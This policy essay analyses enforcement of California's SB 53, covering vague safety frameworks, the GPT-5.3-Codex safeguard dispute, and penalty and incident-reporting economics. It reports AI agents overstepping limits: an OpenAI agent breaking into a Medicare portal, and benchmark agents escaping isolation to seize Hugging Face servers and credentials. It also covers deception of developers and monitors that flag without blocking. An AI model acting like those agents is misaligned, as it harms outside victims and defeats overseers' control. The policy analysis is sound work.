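California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state punish a company for departing from its own published safety framework. The company wrote those rules itself and decided how exact they would be, whereas governments wrote the rules against training models in secret.

### What SB 53 penalises

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its fines apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and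 the risks of using the company's own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards.

The penalty clause, which Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces, lists four failures:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- failing to report an incident;
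- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue under separate protections.

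The law does not penalise a company for a false statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and leaves out a required safeguard has no equivalent defence, though a court might treat the mistake as less severe.

### Ranking the failures by how easily outsiders can check them

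Departures from a framework appear twice in this ranking, which runs from easiest to hardest, because so much depends on the wording.

1. **A missing document.** Anyone can look for the framework on the company's website. The exception is a regular summary of risks from internal use, which goes confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, so only that office knows whether it arrived.
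2. **A departure from a precise promise.** Suppose a framework commits the company to a named test before every release. SB 53 also requires a transparency report at release, with summaries of the company's risk assessments and their results. An outsider can compare the two documents.
3. **A false statement.** If the company claims to have run a test that it skipped, the comparison finds nothing wrong. The attorney general needs logs or a witness, and has to show that the good-faith exception does not apply.
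4. **An unreported incident.** A missing report proves nothing without evidence of an incident.
5. **A departure from a vague promise.** An investigator could read every log and still not know whether the company had taken "appropriate" precautions. More evidence doesn't help much when the argument is about what the promise meant.

Incomplete documents fall between the first two. A reader with the list of ten topics can spot a missing one. But the law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, so a paragraph with very little in it may be enough. Companies may also redact text to protect trade secrets or security if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. An outsider can't check a redacted promise, but an investigator might be able to.

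A company can also change its framework before doing something the old version prohibited. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. Suppose a company rewrites a clause on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the new clause three weeks later. It is unclear from the law's text which version the release had to follow.

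### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's new AI safety law. The group claimed that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

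Much of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It conceded that readers might think the safeguards applied to internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

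OpenAI probably did not have the safeguards, whether or not they were mandatory. According to the system card, OpenAI monitored the model's internal use asynchronously, so it could flag harmful behaviour but not block it. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment risks call for. The allegation therefore depends mainly on what the promise meant and, if OpenAI's reading is right, on how autonomous the model was.

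The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes. It found that the model's results in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model early, saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning, and it solved none.

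OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough to leave the safeguards out. There may be a reason for the difference, but a rule that demanded caution in both cases would have required the safeguards.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording of the promise did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. The Midas Project's objection is hard to answer, because a company's reading of its own rule deserves less weight when it first appears alongside the product that the rule might have delayed.

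Even so, the public evidence is strong enough to justify demanding documents but not to justify a fine. The first documents to demand are the emails and drafts from when OpenAI wrote the clause. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if its staff discussed autonomy as a condition in those drafts. If nobody mentioned autonomy until the model was nearly ready, the Midas Project would have a strong case.

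The public does not know whether the state has asked for those documents. The attorney general's office, which alone can bring the case, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such secrecy is normal, but it leaves other developers unsure how likely punishment is.

A similar argument followed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin thought a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have met the framework's criteria for "Critical" cyber capability, a level at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it continues development. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. Both were again relying on their own reading of criteria that OpenAI had written and would itself apply.

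### Why developers may prefer vague promises

If an authority can enforce only precise promises, a developer that makes them runs a greater risk of punishment than a vaguer rival. Suppose the chance of a fine for a departure is 50% under precise wording and 10% under vague wording. Vague wording then saves a violator an average of $400,000 if the fine is $1 million, and $200 million if the fine is $500 million. Heavy fines can therefore encourage vagueness as they can encourage concealment, but vagueness is legal and costs almost nothing. Raising the fine without setting a standard for the wording could make frameworks worse.

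The clearest example so far comes from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in which Gallagher, a critic of the industry, presents the Midas Project's findings. She reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, even though it already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. In her account, the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed policy remains voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document.

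The timing is consistent with the incentive but doesn't prove the motive. A company might reasonably want a short legal document that stays stable while its engineers revise the longer one. The effect on enforcement is similar either way, because the law doesn't cover the more specific promises.

The current fine is also too small to explain much of this vagueness. Developers probably worry more that a precise promise could delay a valuable product or lead to an embarrassing public dispute. Those worries existed before SB 53 and would remain if it were repealed.

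Precise promises also have problems. Gallagher describes a framework that xAI published in August 2025, which barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The score was clearly above the limit, but xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute was about the rule's scope. xAI later released another model that scored 49%. The score alone can't show whether the model had really improved or had been trained for the test. xAI released the coding model before SB 53 took effect, so that release could not have violated the law.

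Google's framework had a looser trigger, promising new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a material increase by any normal reading. Google first answered that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out additional safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. If she is right, the vagueness of "material" mattered less than the fact that only Google could confirm which model Deep Think was using.

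A strict threshold can also distort the measurements it depends on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because acknowledging those abilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a law that set precise thresholds and let the company do the measuring would increase that pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds.

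Vague wording carries some risk for developers too, because critics can allege a breach when the company believes it complied, as happened to OpenAI. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to be clear. But courts are usually reluctant to punish someone under an ambiguous rule, and a civil fine is much closer to punishment than an ordinary contract dispute is.

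### Making the promises easier to check

The most direct remedy is for the state to require minimum content in safety frameworks. Gallagher contrasts the present system, in which companies write their own standards, with accounting, where an expert board overseen by a federal regulator writes them. A law could require every framework to name its tests, set a threshold for each and state what the company must do when a model crosses it. An outsider could then check for a missing threshold as easily as for a missing document.

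The main argument against this is that the standards would go out of date. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing the details, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to find the best standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

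This is a good objection to writing test scores into a statute. It is weaker against a rule that the company must choose some test and some threshold. A standard template could ask for the same details from every developer and leave the answers to them:

- which ability triggers the safeguard, and whether any other condition must also hold;
- which test measures that ability, and who runs it;
- what the company will do if the test is inconclusive;
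- whether the safeguard must be in place before training, internal use or public release.

The first and third of these would have settled most of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before the model existed. A company using a template can still choose a weak threshold, but outsiders can easily see that it is weak and compare it with its rivals' thresholds.

Certified statements would help when outsiders cannot see the relevant facts. At each release, a named executive would confirm that the company had followed its framework and list the checks supporting that conclusion. US law has required chief executives to certify financial reports in a similar way since 2002. SB 53 already bans false statements about compliance, but a general expression of confidence is hard to disprove and easy to defend as reasonable. A specific claim, such as "We ran this test on the final model on 3 February", is either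 true or false. Certification would work badly if the framework's promises were vague, because an executive could sincerely certify compliance with almost any of them.

None of these remedies would resolve a dispute about meaning before a model reaches the public. Gallagher points out that no independent body has that job. A regulator could offer binding interpretations on request, so that a company unsure what its own clause means would have to ask before the release rather than explain itself afterwards. The regulator would need to decide quickly, since a three-month wait would give companies a reason not to ask.

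In August 2026 OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53 that would set a minimum duty for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had lobbied against the law the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI could be motivated by both safety and competition. Such a duty would help enforcement because the state would write one version for everyone, so no developer could draft a looser one for itself.

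### What a $1 million fine can deter

Gallagher argues that $1 million is too little to matter to OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion, or to Anthropic, whose annual revenue was approaching $20 billion (about $1 million every 26 minutes). But whether a fine deters a breach depends on what the company gains from the breach. Even a very rich company gains almost nothing by refusing to post a document, so $1 million may be enough to deter that breach.

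The $1 million cap on the fine is much too small when compliance would delay a product. Suppose a safeguard takes two weeks to build, and the delay costs a company with $20 billion in annual revenue 1% of its revenue for those two weeks. Skipping the safeguard then gains the company about $7.7 million. If the state punishes half of all violators and 5% of compliant companies, the fine has to exceed $17 million to deter the violation.

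The number of violations could change this result. The cap applies "per violation", but the penalty clause has no rule for counting violations. A single release without a safeguard might count as one violation, or as one for each day the safeguard was missing. Nolan reports that fines could reach millions of dollars, depending on the breach's severity and duration. In the example, the attorney general would need to prove 18 violations at the maximum rate.

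Penalties in other states are not much higher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027. The higher limit gives a company caught once a stronger reason to comply the next time, but $3 million is still less than the gain in the example. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which could deter violations more than a modestly larger fine would because they raise the chance of catching a violator.

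Fines from several states could add up if one release broke all their laws. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the California, New York and Illinois measures, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, centre on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The states are likely to share a weakness as a result, since a company could write one vague framework for all of them and the same evidence could then fail in every state.

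A company's other losses may matter more than the fine. A public finding of breach could drive away customers or staff, lead legislators to impose stricter rules, or attract attention from other authorities. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California was not among the 15, and the letter did not rely on SB 53. A company that misleads the public about its safeguards could face similar claims.

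Like fines, these losses deter only if violators suffer them more often than compliant companies do. In the example, the $1 million fine provides about $450,000 of deterrence, so other losses have to supply the remaining $7.2 million. If 60% of violators and 20% of compliant companies face a damaging public accusation, the accusation has to cost a company at least $18 million. Vague wording would probably narrow the gap between the two rates, making accusations a weaker deterrent. No one has measured these rates for AI developers.

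The wording of the promise therefore affects almost every part of the case:

| | Departure from a precise promise | Departure from a vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | Anyone, if the release report covers it; otherwise staff | Mostly staff |
| Can they tell it from lawful conduct? | Usually, unless the scope is in doubt | Often not, even with full access |
| What does hiding it cost? | A false report, which is a second violation | Very little |
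| Does anyone find it before the damage? | Perhaps on release day, but later for internal use | Rarely |
| Can investigators attribute it? | Yes, to the company that made the promise | Yes, if they can establish a breach |
| What penalty does the evidence support? | A fine, once the company has had a chance to reply | A demand for clarification and documents |

### Implementation in November 2026

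California was still working out how to apply SB 53 almost a year after it took effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, says the law lets companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation, and concludes that California will need stronger means of evaluating AI systems. Officials could therefore address part of the problem of vague promises by issuing guidance, without waiting for a new law.

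Eight days later, the state published recommendations that go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a proposal for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Governor Newsom had recently signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. The baseline standards are still only a recommendation. Until the legislature acts, those auditors may have little to check beyond companies' voluntary promises.

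Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual, anonymised summary of reports from whistleblowers at AI companies. The summary may reveal that employees have reported departures from a framework without showing which company was responsible. By then, the Department of Technology must also advise on which developers the law should cover, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer meets the definition. SB 53 sets no such test for the promises in the frameworks.

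## Failing to report a safety incident

A company that files no incident report is in breach only if an incident happened, the rule covered it and the company knew about it. In the Medicare case of 2026, everyone now agrees that the incident happened and that the company knew about it, but probably no rule required a report.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from government emails, explains that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent tried a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It sent commands to the server through the public reporting page without an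 account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in a review of past agent runs that it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after the email.

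So OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell the victim. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited to tell the victim because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

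On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, the victim of the breach, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it unless both agreed. He may only have wanted time to finish the investigation, but a regulator can't rely on victims to announce an incident that the company has kept quiet.

### Which reporting duties applied

Australia has new laws that make firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Future rules may add a matching duty for AI companies whose products cause the breach, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion.

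It is less clear whether the intrusion itself was lawful. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. But the federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, that nobody had formally reported a crime.

California's SB 53 does require OpenAI to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA recognises four kinds:

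- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

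The Medicare intrusion injured nobody and did little damage, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Public accounts describe an agent getting past the portal's defences, which is different from deceiving OpenAI.

The Institute for Law and AI reaches the same conclusion about the much larger Hugging Face breach. Its explainer for technical staff at AI companies says the breach "likely did not qualify" because the bar for mandatory reports is so high. There is some doubt about the fourth category, because a hacking test is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the state would still have to prove a materially increased catastrophic risk, and experts could easily disagree about that. Even if an incident qualifies, the company has to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether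 it involved internal use, and doesn't have to hand over any logs.

Illinois has a shorter deadline. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms the deadlines in the signed version. The exact trigger below comes from an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

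| | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives an ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general |

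The Illinois bill defines a critical safety incident as California does, so it would probably have missed the Medicare case too. If both laws had covered the case and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August in California and 15 August in Illinois. Its email would have been 14 and 26 days late, respectively. Kwon's explanation would have been a weaker excuse in Illinois, where a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period.

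Australia may choose a broader trigger for reporting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a government review of the case recommended that ministers "consider" requiring misaligned behaviour (actions that a model's users did not intend) and cyber incidents involving agents to be reported within a set time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and announced that reporting would be mandatory, under legislation planned for 2027.

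A rule that based reporting on what the model did, whether or not anyone died, would cover the Medicare case, but it could also give the regulator more reports than it could review. Goldstein and Salib cite an Axios report that AI companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. One compromise would be to require a full report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, and only a periodic count of lesser misbehaviour.

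### How other incidents came to light

Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By October, Goldstein and Salib counted four such cases. Google disclosed its cases less voluntarily, confirming in September, after press reports, that Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May.

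Voluntary disclosure reveals only the incidents that a company looked for, recognised and decided to publish. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that staff had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for intrusions like OpenAI's into Australian government websites and had found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic's record of disclosing incidents makes this claim more believable, but the search matters more, because silence from a company that hadn't searched would be much weaker evidence.

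The Google case suggests that insiders or victims know about some incidents for a while without the public finding out. We can't tell how many from one example. Google may have been preparing an announcement, or it may have told the three companies privately.

Of these cases, the Medicare one gives the most reason to worry about how much remains hidden, because the victim was a government agency with its own security staff and it still missed the intrusion. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Some may have noticed already, but the public figures don't show how many.

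A regulator could use that missing number to estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose a company's review finds 100 intrusions, victims independently report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company found half of the incidents that victims noticed. If it also found about half of all incidents, the total is

(100 × 20) / 10 = 200,

and 90 of them are on neither list. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the two searches are independent. Both would probably find noisy intrusions more easily than quiet ones, so the true total would be higher.

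No public data yet allow such a calculation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law (see the section on CounselStack), so outsiders can't check whether a company has filed any. The state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary listing no incidents could result from good safety, a high reporting threshold or companies failing to report incidents.

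### Deadlines that start at discovery

Both American deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. That is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also lets a company avoid reporting by not checking its logs.

Searching for safety incidents is expensive. In October, OpenAI reported spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which used about 7,000 dedicated chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data. Sixty days at that rate would cost more than $30 million. The review led to a parliamentary hearing and left the company with many victims to notify. A rival that skipped such a review would have saved the money, and if the reporting deadline started only at discovery, it could legally have reported nothing.

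Shortening the reporting deadline would, if anything, make this worse, because it makes finding an incident more burdensome without giving companies another reason to search. The law has to require companies to search for incidents. It could set a minimum level of monitoring, require companies to keep agent logs for a fixed period, and count the deadline from when a company knew or should have known of the incident.

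A "should have known" standard invites hindsight bias, because almost any intrusion looks obvious once someone has found the right log. Better monitoring at one company can make the standard easier to apply to others. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. If one developer can do that routinely, a rival that takes two months will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known sooner.

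### A lower penalty for those who report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the kind of enforcement model that Becker had used. A violator can report the breach and pay a fixed fine, r, or stay silent and pay a larger fine, F, with probability p. If it cares only about the average cost, it reports when

r < pF.

If a violator who stays silent has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $100 million, silence costs $20 million on average. Setting the fine for violators who report themselves just under that, say at $19.9 million, is enough to make them come forward.

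The discount barely weakens deterrence, because a company considering the breach now expects to lose $19.9 million instead of $20 million. If ten companies commit it anyway, an authority without self-reporting catches two on average and collects $200 million. Under self-reporting, all ten report and pay $199 million in total, and the authority saves the cost of investigating them. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, since they swap a small chance of a large fine for a certain payment.

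For AI safety, what an authority learns from incident reports probably matters more than the savings. If it hears of ten intrusions instead of two, it can warn more victims and may notice that several had the same cause.

But self-reporting can't make up for poor detection. If only the company's own logs show an incident and the chance of detection is 2%, the fine for a reported incident has to be below $2 million. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, with a 20% chance of detection, it would have to be below $200,000. The authority must also keep looking for companies that don't report, or the chance of detection will fall and companies will stop reporting.

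Reporting also has costs that the authority doesn't control, such as lost customers and lawsuits. Call these D. A company that reports suffers them for certain, while a silent one suffers them only if someone finds out. Reporting now pays only if r + D < p(F + D), or

r < pF − (1 − p)D.

In the example, publicity that costs the company $10 million lowers the highest workable fine for a reported incident from $20 million to $12 million. If publicity costs $25 million or more, the company won't report even if the fine is zero. This is a good reason to keep reports confidential at first, as California does. Victims still need to hear about the incident quickly, so the confidentiality shouldn't apply to them.

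### Should concealment cost more than the incident?

The same model gives a minimum penalty for concealment. Let A be the penalty for the incident and C the extra penalty for hiding it. Leaving publicity aside, a company reports if A < p(A + C), which means that

C > A(1 − p)/p.

If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being detected, the extra penalty for hiding it has to be more than four times the penalty for the incident itself. For an incident with a $20 million penalty, the extra penalty has to be more than $80 million, which brings the total to the $100 million in the earlier example. If the chance of detection is 5%, the extra penalty has to be more than 19 times the penalty for the incident.

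If the incident was an honest accident that carries no penalty, A is zero, but the company still loses D to publicity by reporting it. Any penalty for hiding the accident would be enough if D were also zero. With D at $10 million, C has to exceed $40 million. A maximum penalty of $1 million would work only if publicity cost the company less than $250,000, which is hard to believe of any frontier developer.

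There is also a moral case for the heavier penalty. An accident may involve no bad intent, but a company that hides one does so by choice and leaves the victim exposed to a danger it already knows about. Concealment can also be easier to prove. The state has to show that a reportable incident occurred and that the company knew about it by a certain date. An internal record like OpenAI's from August could prove the second point without anyone having to judge how careful the company's testing was.

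A very heavy penalty can discourage a company that has already missed the deadline from reporting at all, though. If the penalty for confessing on day 20 is the same as for getting caught a year later, the company has no reason to confess. The penalty should therefore rise with each day of delay but stay below the average penalty the company would face by staying silent. Companies can also make honest mistakes about the threshold, since two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an incident showed a "materially increased" risk. A huge fine for guessing wrong would lead companies to report everything. Knowingly concealing a clear case deserves a heavier penalty than the incident itself, but in a borderline case the evidence usually supports no more than a warning and an order to report.

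### Aviation's limited immunity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's history of its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

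The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting scheme the next year. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still make a finding of violation. The immunity has limits:

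- the violation must be inadvertent;
- it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The ten days start at the violation or when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it, so a pilot doesn't gain extra time by avoiding learning of a violation.

OpenAI would have struggled to qualify under such rules. It sent its email 29 days after the first known record of the intrusion, and breaking into a government server might count as a crime. The limit on earlier violations would also matter because it had more than 100 organisations to notify, though a regulator might treat incidents with one cause as a single violation.

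Aviation's confidentiality is harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so leaving names out of a report protects the person who wrote it. But only a few companies train frontier models, and readers of an anonymous report about an agent that hacked a health portal would soon work out which company was involved. An AI scheme could still have one body collect reports and another punish, and it could accept reports from individual engineers as well as companies.

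### Employees as a means of detection

When the victim sees nothing, an employee may be the only person able to contradict the company's silence. Suppose each person who knows of a hidden incident has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

or about 40% if ten people know and 79% if 30 do. Real employees are not independent. They share the same managers, the same lawyers and often the same fear of retaliation, so the true chance is probably lower.

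The possibility of whistleblowing also strengthens the incentive to self-report, even if nobody blows the whistle. If it raises the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the average cost of silence in the main example doubles to $40 million. The authority can then raise the fine for self-reported incidents to just under that amount, which deters more breaches. To preserve the incentive to report first, a safe harbor should end once the authority has heard of the incident from someone else.

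SB 53 protects this channel only in part. Its special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They apply when these employees report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to the victim or the press. The employees also need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the law leaves the burden of reporting imminent harm to an ambiguously defined group of staff.

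These provisions would have given little help to an engineer who wanted to tell Services Australia about the portal in August. The incident probably fell below the reporting threshold, so the company broke no rule by staying silent, and an Australian agency is not on the list. A high threshold for company reports therefore also narrows what employees can safely disclose. Other California whistleblower law still applies, and SB 53 helps the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

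| | Incident that the victim notices | Incident recorded only in the developer's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | The victim, and the developer if it checks | The developer's staff, if they look |
| Can they tell silence from lawful conduct? | Yes, if the incident is clearly above the threshold | Only with the logs, and often not even then |
| What does hiding it cost? | A lot, since the victim keeps its own records | Very little |
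| Does anyone find it before the damage? | Sometimes, while the intrusion is under way | Rarely, without real-time monitoring |
| Can investigators attribute it? | Yes, once they trace the incident to a developer | Yes, since the logs belong to the developer |
| What penalty does the evidence support? | A fine, if records show that the developer knew | An inspection of the logs, then a fine if they prove knowledge |

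### Whether a safe harbor becomes a cheap licence

Australian companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties under the planned rules, according to HeadTopics. But a company could treat the reduced penalty as the price of committing a breach. Suppose a breach is worth $10 million to a company, but committing it and staying silent costs $20 million on average, so the company complies. If a safe harbor cuts the fine for reporting to $5 million, the company can commit the breach, report it promptly and still gain $5 million.

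Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to keep the discount small. With a reporting fine of $19.9 million, the breach still loses money. But the authority may have to offer a bigger discount if reporting brings extra publicity. In the earlier example, where publicity cost $10 million, the reporting fine had to fall to $12 million. The company also pays for the publicity, so reporting costs it about $22 million, the same as staying silent costs on average. The breach therefore still loses money as long as the discount only offsets the cost of the extra publicity.

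That reply works less well in practice, because nobody knows p or D very precisely, and an authority eager for reports will be tempted to offer too much. Aviation's limits are a sensible safeguard, because they would exclude a company that planned the breach or kept repeating it. The protection should also cover only the fine and leave the company to compensate its victims, because otherwise it could break the rules at their expense.

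## AI agents that break into outside systems

Services Australia never noticed the agent in its Medicare portal, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the agents that broke into its servers in July 2026. It announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. The evidence in the Hugging Face case is unusually good, so the case is a useful test of whether the law should punish AI companies only for harm of this kind.

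### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep them off the open internet and apart from one another, but some escaped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds OpenAI's first contact with the victim.

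| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's hacking tests are under way again after a security incident |
| 10 July | An agent shares Hugging Face credentials that it found exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents take control of Hugging Face servers and collect more credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
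| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

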